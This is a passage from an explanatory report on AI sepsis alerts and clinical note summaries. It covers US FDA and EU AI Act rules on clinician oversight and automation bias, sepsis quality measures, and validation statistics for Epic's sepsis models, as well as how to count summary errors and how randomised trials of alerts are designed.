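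The shared wording comes from a regulation, 21 CFR 880.6316, which the FDA created when it authorised ImmunoScore. Every product of this type must carry a statement that clinicians should not use its output as the sole basis for determining the presence or risk of sepsis. The regulation also requires:

- tests on patients whose data the developer did not use for training, with results for relevant subgroups
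- a study showing that the intended users can interpret the output correctly in the setting where they will use it
- a description of the inputs and of situations in which the software may perform poorly
- a plan for monitoring accuracy after sale and telling users about it.

In the order that set these conditions, the FDA lists "overreliance on the device" as a risk to health, and unnecessary treatment as a possible result of putting a patient in too high a risk category. So the FDA expects some clinicians to treat on a false signal. Its main safeguards against overreliance are the label, the information shown alongside the output, and the user study. Bayesian Health reports that its user study tested comprehension and usability for critical tasks, but a nurse can pass such a test and still follow a flag too readily on a crowded ward.

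### How the FDA decides which software to regulate

Some decision support software is exempt from these requirements. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, it does not count as a medical device if it meets all four of the criteria that Congress set. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version published on 6 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what the FDA intends to regulate.

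The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors. Repeated measurements of the same thing, such as hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, count as a pattern, but a single blood pressure reading is ordinary medical information. The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or published guidelines.

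The third criterion requires the software to support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. A list of treatment options for a doctor to consider meets it, but a specific diagnosis or an instruction to treat does not. However, the FDA has said it will not enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

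The fourth, which matters most for alerts, is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and describe its results. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. A doctor choosing between treatments for chronic kidney disease could read this information and compare it with the guideline behind the recommendation.

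A nurse responding to a sepsis alarm probably could not independently review the basis for it. The FDA therefore holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, however well the developer explains it. Its examples of regulated devices include software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional, and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

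Here is how the criteria apply to the two kinds of output in this reference.

| To escape regulation, the software must | Sepsis alert | Summary of notes for a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse images, signals or patterns | Depends on the inputs | Usually meets it if it uses only text |
| Work with medical information | Depends on the inputs | Meets it |
| Support judgment without directing it | Fails if it gives a specific diagnostic output | Usually meets it |
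| Let the clinician review the basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on whether the clinician can check the sources |

### Why urgency now falls under the fourth criterion

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated urgency as a reason for failing the third criterion. Critics considered this a narrow reading of a criterion that does not mention time. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the FDA moved the limit on urgency from its discussion of the third criterion to that of the fourth, without changing its overall approach. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, notes that the FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion.

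The National Law Review pointed out that the first version of the FDA's January guidance still tied time-critical decisions to the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted such references from two pages in the version of 29 January, and its revision history describes this as a minor correction. In the guidance's example, however, sepsis alarms still fail "Criterion 3 or 4" because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions.

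The move has a practical effect because the FDA relaxed the third criterion at the same time. The FDA is now lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. An urgent sepsis alert fails the fourth criterion, so the leniency would not cover it even if a developer argued that assessing the patient for sepsis was the only appropriate recommendation.

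Covington observes that it remains unclear what counts as "urgent", though the FDA's examples give some idea. The agency would not enforce its requirements against software that estimates a patient's general risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It also treats a prediction of hospital admission for heart failure, based on daily measurements, as support for an urgent decision. Stanford's alert is meant to give 6 to 18 hours' warning, so the FDA would very probably regulate it.

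### Which summaries escape

The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet the third criterion. Software that gathers possible post-operative care instructions for a clinician to assemble into discharge papers can therefore go unregulated. Software that only displays or prints medical information does not count as clinical decision support. The FDA is also lenient towards software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis based on guidelines, if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. Software is a regulated device if it analyses the scan itself or gives recommendations to patients.

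On this reading, a language model that condenses notes for a physician would often fall outside device regulation. The FDA does not discuss such models specifically, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address. The fourth criterion is difficult to apply to summaries because it is meant to let clinicians check the basis of a recommendation they can see. The San Diego physicians who tried Epic's summary tool complained mostly of missing information. Links to the source notes would help a reader check what the summary contains, but would not show which facts it had left out.

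Whether software is regulated depends more on its purpose than on its technology. San Diego's combined system uses a language model to read notes so that it can decide whether to show a sepsis alert, which fits the FDA's example of a regulated alarm. Software that only summarized the same notes might not be regulated.

### Can an urgent label rely on clinical judgment?

The FDA regulates sepsis alerts because clinicians have too little time to review the basis of the recommendation. Yet the label it requires depends on clinicians' own assessment, which appears to be the same review the FDA thinks they cannot do.

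Reviewing the basis of Bayesian Health's flag is different from examining the patient. To review the flag's basis, a nurse would need to understand how 115 inputs affect the result, whom the company tested the software on and which data are missing for this patient. The FDA examines much of this before the product goes on sale, so the nurse does not have to. The nurse can still see whether the patient is confused, whether the skin is mottled and whether there is a dialysis catheter below the collarbone. A label can reasonably require this examination even when nobody has time to study the software.

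That answer works only if clinicians examine the patient with an open mind. The FDA warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks time to consider other information, which would include bedside findings. The label therefore depends on independent judgment in situations where, by the FDA's own account, clinicians are less likely to exercise it. The FDA cites Cummings (2004), a conference paper on decision support from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Experiments with clinicians are a better guide to how strong the effect is in hospitals.

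At 11.7%, about eight of every nine flags are false or badly timed. Anyone who regards the product as safe is assuming that clinicians will catch these errors when they assess the patient. The clearance study cannot confirm that assumption, because it compared flags with physicians' later judgments and did not measure what clinicians did after seeing a flag.

Hospital policy can also remove the step between an alert and treatment. The FDA does not regard a standard order set as a device if the software only offers it as an option for a professional and meets the other criteria. A hospital can pair such an order set with an FDA-cleared alert and instruct staff to start the orders whenever the alert appears. The hospital's policy then requires treatment without an examination, although neither product does. The FDA has not reviewed that policy or its effect on patients.

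### What European law will ask of hospitals

European law places more of the duty on the hospital. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk systems. These systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Most software that guides diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment under European device law.

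Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system is a "deployer" and must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for authority is the most relevant to Hart's case, because he had the training to recognise the danger of giving the fluid, but the charge nurse could tell him to give it anyway. A European hospital with a similar protocol would have to decide in advance who may depart from it. It could hardly claim to have given a nurse effective oversight if the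 nurse could exercise it only by refusing an order.

These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply to high-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, they will apply from 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that device manufacturers gained 12 months.

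The delay arose partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

Three other changes in the July regulation affect alerts:

- **Older systems.** A system of the same type and model as one sold before the deadline can stay on the market without the new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. The original Act has a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. An alert that a private hospital installs in 2027 could thus remain outside Articles 14 and 26 for years.
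- **Overlap with device law.** By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit. Article 26 is not, so the hospital's duty to assign competent people with authority would remain.
- **Training.** Providers and deployers used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. They now have to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

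The regulation's definition of a safety component also excludes software intended solely to assist users or make a service more efficient. A summary tool sold to save physicians time may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules unless it is a medical device in its own right. As in the United States, the law focuses more on alerts than on summaries.

### Professional duty and the power to refuse

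Professional bodies endorse clinical judgment in broad terms. The American Nurses Association's position statement *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) treats AI as an adjunct to nurses' knowledge and skill and holds nurses accountable for their practice when they use it. The American Medical Association's 2023 principles state that the greater the potential harm to the patient, the earlier a physician should apply clinical judgment to an AI recommendation. Under that principle, a physician could reasonably let a nurse go to the bedside in response to an alert, but would want to consider the patient before anyone gave two litres of fluid.

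Being accountable for care does not give a nurse power over an employer's protocol. National Nurses United, a trade union, has campaigned for nurses' right to use their professional judgment over AI, because its members may have to choose between following a protocol and doing what they think is best for the patient. A professional statement may help a nurse explain a refusal afterwards, but it cannot stop a manager from telling the nurse to follow the protocol.

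Some state laws require human judgment in related situations. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI alone deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision. Texas's SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. Neither law was written to protect a hospital nurse who overrides a sepsis protocol. A patient's claim would fall under negligence law.

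Under a Utah pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic may renew common medicines for long-term conditions without a physician approving each renewal. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the pilot excludes controlled drugs. The software makes a decision that hospital rules reserve for a clinician. But a clinician has already chosen the medicine, the patient is usually stable, and the system can pass a doubtful case to a physician. A sepsis alert concerns a new diagnosis in a patient whose condition may be worsening within hours, so a good result in Utah would be little evidence for letting such an alert order treatment.

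### How time limits turn alerts into orders

Treatment guidelines and quality measures affect how clinicians respond to an alert more directly than the alert's product label does. The best-known sepsis guidelines are published by the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of intensive care and other specialists. In the 2021 edition, the time allowed for treatment depends on how ill the patient is and how likely sepsis is.

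| Patient | Advice on antibiotics in the 2021 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Possible or probable sepsis with shock | Immediately, ideally within one hour |
| Probable sepsis without shock | Immediately, ideally within one hour |
| Possible sepsis without shock | Rapid assessment first, then within three hours if concern persists |
| Low likelihood of infection, without shock | Hold back and keep monitoring |

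In the third row, clinicians have ample time for reassessment. Under the guideline, they should use it to take a history, examine the patient and test for both infectious and other causes. The 2026 edition also allows them to test and reassess first when there is reasonable doubt about sepsis, as the expert in CHEST Physician explained. An alert alone cannot determine which row a patient belongs in. Because its positive predictive value is 11.7%, most patients without shock who trigger it belong in the third or fourth row until a clinician finds evidence that moves them to a higher one.

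The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programmes, also assesses American hospitals on a quality measure called SEP-1. It requires the standard bundle, with the tests and antibiotics due within three hours of the onset of severe sepsis, an older term for sepsis with organ failure. It requires the full volume of fluid only for patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate. A case passes only if the hospital completes every step that applies to the patient. The agency publishes the results and, since the 2026 fiscal year, has used them to adjust payments.

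The three hours begin when a clinician documents severe sepsis, not when the alert appears. They can also begin when the record contains a suspected infection, at least two general signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse, and evidence of organ failure, all within six hours of one another. Different people may make these entries without any of them noticing that together they start the three-hour period. A hospital therefore has good reason to buy software that detects the combination, and to attach orders to the alert so that nobody misses a step.

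In this way, a signal meant to prompt an examination can turn into an instruction to treat, although the measure does not require this. Three hours is enough for a bedside examination in almost any hospital, and if the clinician examines the patient and finds no reason to suspect infection, the three-hour clock may never start. If it has started, a clinician can document soon afterwards that the patient does not have severe sepsis, and the case may be excluded from the measure. Some hospitals have chosen a stricter limit, such as the one in Wenzhou, which aims to give antibiotics within an hour of the alert.

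SEP-1 also allows for patients like Hart's. A physician or other prescriber can order less than the full volume of fluid and record the reason, such as kidney failure or concern about fluid overload, and the case can still pass. Scientific American says only that Hart's case happened a few years earlier, so an older version of the measure, without this allowance, may have applied. Even under the present version, Hart, a nurse without prescribing powers, would have needed to find a prescriber to order the smaller volume before the fluid started.

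## How often alerts and summaries are right

Staff have to respond to every false alert, with either a bedside visit or immediate treatment, depending on hospital policy. The number of false alerts depends on the software's accuracy, which researchers measure in validation studies. They collect the software's scores for a large group of patients, determine later which patients had the condition, and count how many of those the software had flagged beforehand. The diagnosis has to come later because doctors can be certain of sepsis only after the fact, as the Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

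A validation study cannot show that an alert helps patients. An alert for a patient who is already on antibiotics counts as a success in the study, but the patient gains nothing from it. In some of these studies the software runs silently, calculating scores that no clinician sees. Measuring benefit requires studies of what clinicians do with alerts and what then happens to patients.

Besides sensitivity and positive predictive value, most validation studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is, so software can have an excellent AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review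 of sepsis detection in children, includes an extreme example from 537,837 emergency visits. The model had an AUROC of 0.990 and flagged 84.5% of the children with severe sepsis and 1.0% of the others. Its positive predictive value was only 6.31% because severe sepsis was so rare, with the figures implying about 8 cases per 10,000 visits.

### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

In the best-known validation, published in 2021, a University of Michigan team tested the first sepsis model that Epic supplied with its record system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in that test. It therefore missed about two of every three patients with sepsis and produced about seven false alarms for every true one.

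Epic released a second version in 2022. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a pooled analysis of 22 studies, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65 and the Deterioration Index 0.79. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to a newer validation of its current sepsis model at four American health systems.

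The newer study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits as well as admissions. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

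| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
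| Median lead time before the clinicians' first sepsis order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%, so the new version is clearly better. But a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan and at none of the other three, so a hospital cannot simply use another's threshold. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

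The model did better at the two systems where most cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think it probably detects infections that patients have on arrival more easily than those that start in hospital. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Massachusetts, with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, so the patients with sepsis stand out less.

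The lead times include only patients whom the model flagged correctly, and they vary widely. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct flags came less than 1.3 hours before the patient met the definition, and another quarter came more than 81 hours before. A flag more than three days early may have had little to do with the infection that followed, and it would not have been a reason to start antibiotics that day.

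The 60% sensitivity also makes the model look better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. This removed patients who developed sepsis within that hour, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model gave a usable warning for about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% in Michigan.

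### Counting patients or counting predictions

Epic's model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for several days has hundreds of scores. Researchers can check whether the model ever flagged the patient or whether each individual prediction was right. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the model both ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, where the model's second version was running silently and without local tuning. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these, or 3.3%.

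The researchers counted a patient as flagged if the patient's highest score reached 25, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The model flagged 650 patients with sepsis, missed 399, and flagged about 3,830 patients without sepsis. The positive predictive value was therefore 14.5% (650 of about 4,480), or about six false alerts for every true one.

The count per prediction went hour by hour through each patient's stay, starting two hours after admission. Each hour, the highest score from the previous two hours was checked against whether sepsis began within the next eight. On average, 4% of the positive predictions were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

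The gap comes partly from repetition. A patient without sepsis who has a high score at six different hours adds one false alert to the first count and six to the second. The count per patient also covers different periods for patients with and without sepsis. For those with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts. For those without sepsis, it includes false alerts at any time, but half of these patients left within 4.7 hours, which left few chances for a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUROC does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

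The 4% figure is more relevant to a nurse answering alerts on a shift, who has to judge whether each alert means that the patient is about to become septic. It may somewhat understate the alerts' accuracy, because the method counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, and because many hospitals would not show an alert for every high hourly score. The count per patient suits a decision that staff make once in a stay, such as whether to put someone on a watch list. The four-system study had similar results to the 4% figure. Only 2% to 4% of positive predictions came true within four hours, and with a 12-hour limit, staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case.

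A 4% probability still justifies a visit under the invented thresholds used earlier, but the clinician would need stronger bedside findings to justify treatment. The findings that justified treatment from a starting probability of 14.5% raise a 4% probability to only about 17%, which is not enough to treat. A hospital that quotes the figure per patient may therefore lead its staff to read too much into each alert.

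Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, as San Diego does for eight or twelve hours after the nurse responds. This reduces the work but can hide a correct alert. When Tuttle's team simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and that the silence then covers the hours just before its onset.

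### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

To count an alert as true or false, researchers need a rule for deciding who had sepsis and when it began. Dutta and colleagues applied three such rules to the same 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where a locally trained copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model ran silently in 2024. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3, which was also the definition used to train the model. SEP-1 is the quality measure described in the previous section. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses its own definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis across the population.

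| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true one | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 8 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 14 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 16 | 1.4 hours |

The number of false alerts per true one doubles between the first row and the last, although the model and the patients are the same, because each definition of sepsis serves a different purpose. Sepsis-3 accepts a culture and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection, so it includes more patients. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment, so it leaves out patients whose doctors soon stopped the antibiotics. The model separates SEP-1 cases from other patients very well, but these cases are so few that most alerts are still false.

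A hospital should therefore validate an alert against the definition closest to its purpose. If it wants to comply with SEP-1, the second row applies, even though the results look better under Sepsis-3. Readers also need to check how a study applied its definition. Wong's team and Tuttle's team both used Sepsis-3 but measured organ failure with different scores, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

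In Massachusetts, the model's positive predictive value never exceeded 50% at any threshold, even at scores that few patients reached. On that evidence, an alert from this model alone never makes sepsis more likely than not. San Diego's combined system had a positive predictive value of 58.2%, so this limit does not apply to all software.

All three studies of the second version share a weakness that changing the alert threshold can't fix. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to electronic records, requires orders for cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis and don't order treatment, the study records the patient as not having sepsis and counts any alert as false, even though hospitals buy the software to catch such cases. Once the software is live, it can also make alerts look more accurate than they are, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and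 antibiotics that help classify the patient as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that the second effect was small, although these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

### Alerts that repeat what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture. If the software treats that order as a sign of risk, it raises the patient's score and issues an alert. If the patient later meets the definition of sepsis, a validation study counts the alert as a correct prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. The software can therefore look accurate even when its alerts give clinicians no new information.

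In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotics as an input. They tested the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, giving it less information each time about what clinicians had already done. The cut-off for the last test was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement.

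| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before clinicians had acted. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one relevant order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

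Part of the drop would be expected of any model, because the record contains less information early in a stay. At the time of the first order, the typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when the definition was met. To separate this effect from that of relying on clinicians' orders, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and other background, and earlier visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison suggests that the shortage of early data explains more than half of the loss, and that reliance on clinicians' orders may explain the rest.

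In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said her team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published good results for patients. Epic's reply is a fair reason to look at outcome studies, but it doesn't contradict the finding. An alert could improve care by reminding a busy team to finish what it had started, even if it never flagged a patient before the team noticed the problem.

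Using the clinicians' first order as the cut-off seems less circular than using the definition of sepsis. In the four-system study, this change reduced the AUROC slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Among the patients the systems flagged correctly, the median lead over clinicians was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. This lead is a much better measure of early warning than lead time before patients met the definition, because the clinicians whom Weissman and colleagues surveyed would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before that point.

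In Massachusetts, the result depended on which order served as the cut-off. Restricting the test to predictions before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made little or no difference, but restricting it to predictions before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3. The lactate result deserves more weight than Dutta's team gives it in concluding that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, because the first lactate order may be the best sign of when suspicion begins. In Michigan, lactate was the first order in 47.1% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, more often than any other. The evidence is still mixed, because a second measure of accuracy, which gives more weight to how many flagged patients have sepsis, rose when the researchers applied the lactate restriction.

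A doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees an alert should be slow to treat the alert as a second opinion. If the software used the order as an input, the alert reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The same caution applies to Bayesian Health's flag, because the company's published summary of the clearance study does not report how accurate the flag was before clinicians placed their first order.

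### Differences between patients, and what silence means

The average results from the Boston-area hospitals hide large differences between groups of patients, especially by age. Among patients under 34, Epic's second version raised few false alarms but caught only 35.2% of sepsis cases, a less certain figure because it comes from 54 cases. Among those over 69, it caught 67.1% but flagged almost a third of the patients without sepsis. A nurse on a ward for older people would therefore see far more false alerts than a colleague with younger patients, even with the same alert threshold.

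None of the three studies of the second version found that it worked clearly worse for adults of any racial group. Near Boston, its sensitivity was 63.1% in white patients, 59.7% in Black patients and 59.1% in Asian patients. These results are only partly reassuring. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group and order fewer cultures and antibiotics, the definition of sepsis excludes the patients they missed, and the comparison cannot reveal the disparity.

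TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a study in JAMA Pediatrics that covered 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York. Epic's paediatric model identified 36% of the 189 children who had sepsis within 24 hours of arrival. Its positive predictive value was 3%, or about 32 false alerts for every true one. Sensitivity was lower in Black children (22%), in children under five and in smaller hospitals, though each of these subgroup figures is based on few children.

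The model's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged children who did not have sepsis, was 99%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the rarity of sepsis, so it gives clinicians little reason to relax when no alert appears. About 11 in every 10,000 children in the study had sepsis, so predicting that no child had it would have been correct more than 99.8% of the time. The model missed about 121 of the 189 cases, which means roughly 7 in every 10,000 unflagged children had sepsis, only about a third less than the rate among all children in the study.

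When a child already looks ill, the absence of an alert is only weak evidence against sepsis. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish child and puts the chance of sepsis at 10%. If the model works as well in such children as in the rest, the absence of an alert lowers that chance to about 7%, which should hardly change what the doctor does next. The researchers warn that relying on the model to satisfy screening requirements may create "a false sense of security" and delay evaluation when no alert appears.

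Epic objected that the study judged its model by the Phoenix criteria, while the model uses a different set, and that each hospital validates and configures the model for its own patients. Definitions of sepsis in children do differ widely. *When Fever Hides Fire* cites a study in which only 301 of the 706 children identified by clinicians or by formal criteria met both standards. The same review describes the 2024 criteria as more restrictive than the older ones. A stricter definition could easily explain a low positive predictive value, because fewer flagged children would qualify. It explains the missed cases less well, since children who meet strict criteria ought to be sicker and easier to detect.

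Epic also cited a study at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta in which children with sepsis received fluids faster after the hospital introduced the model. This appears to be *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which did find faster fluids but also found that the model was less accurate in practice than the vendor had reported.

### How to count the errors in a summary

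An AI summary has no score or threshold that would let researchers simply mark it right or wrong, so they have to compare it with the record and count different kinds of error. They measure inventions as a share of the statements in the summary, and omissions as a share of the facts it should have contained. Suppose a summary makes 20 statements, of which one is invented and the other 19 each report a different important fact. If the record contains 25 important facts, 5% of the statements are inventions and 24% of the important facts are missing. A vendor could truthfully advertise this summary as 95% accurate, because that figure doesn't count omissions.

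The ten San Diego physicians who tried Epic's summary tool complained about missing information roughly nine times as often as about invented or wrong information. This suggests that omissions are the bigger problem, but the number of complaints doesn't show how often each error occurred. The physicians may have overlooked some omissions, which are harder to notice than false statements, and they may have asked for details that a short summary has no room for.

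Someone has to decide which facts are important, and this depends on the task. The kidney transplant tests that one San Diego summary left out would matter a great deal to a doctor about to order two litres of fluid, but much less to one treating a sprained wrist. An evaluation therefore also needs to rate how much harm each error could do. If it only counted errors, it would rank a summary that omits ten old sprains as worse than one that omits a serious allergy, even though the missing allergy is more dangerous.

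Misplaced emphasis is even harder to count, because a summary can have this problem even when every statement is true and no important fact is missing. A summary might open with a patient's long history of back pain and mention a new fever only in the last line. Researchers could test for this by giving some physicians the summary and others the full record, then comparing their decisions.

Checking a summary against the record can also be circular. If an emergency physician wrote "probable sepsis" on the first evening and colleagues copied the phrase into later notes, a faithful summary will repeat it, perhaps as an established diagnosis. The reviewer will find the phrase in the record and count no error, even if the patient never had an infection.

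## Randomised trials of alerts

To find out whether an alert helps patients, researchers switch it on for some patients and off for others, chosen at random. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in everything except the alert, so the alert is the most likely cause of any difference in treatment or survival.

A randomised trial of an alert tests the alert together with the response the hospital attaches to it. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, call this combination the model-plus-workflow package. It includes how the output appears, who receives it and what action it triggers. A score might save lives in a hospital where it brings a senior doctor to the bedside, and do nothing in one where it only changes a colour on a screen. Most of the trials so far date from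 before 2025, so they tested older software.

### Three ways of assigning alerts

The simplest method is to randomise individual patients. A Taiwanese trial of a warning based on electrocardiograms did this with 15,965 patients, who were under the care of only 39 physicians. With this method, the same physician can have patients in both groups. A warning about one patient may make the physician more careful with a patient in the usual-care group, which would make the alert look less useful than it is.

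A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards, teams or shifts at random. This limits the spillover, but patients on one ward share staff and often have similar illnesses. Each extra patient therefore adds less information, so the trial needs more patients to be as precise as one that randomises them individually. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters, because with only four wards, a single unusually good one could decide the result.

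A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every ward eventually gets the alert. All the wards start without it and switch over in random order. The design suits a hospital that plans to install the software anyway. However, patients with the alert arrive later in the trial, on average, than patients without it. If an epidemic begins midway, researchers have to correct for it statistically, and the result depends on that correction.

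Most trials compare the groups with a ratio, such as a relative risk or an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

### Faster antibiotics in the emergency department

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) review a 2022 trial that randomised 598 adults with sepsis at one American emergency department. In the alert group, a trained model flagged the patient's record when the predicted probability of sepsis reached 5%, and the system also messaged a pharmacist. The flag did not interrupt the physician's work. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of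 24.1 days against 22.5. Taj and colleagues give no confidence interval for either result, though they rate the trial at low risk of bias.

The trial report describes no automatic order, so the decision to treat apparently stayed with the physician. This would fit the alert's low threshold, since a 5% probability is above the invented 2% threshold used earlier for a visit but far below the 20% threshold for treatment. Much of the gain may have come from the pharmacist, who can prepare an antibiotic while the physician is still with the patient if told that one may be needed. The trial can't confirm this, since everyone in the alert group had both the flag and the message.

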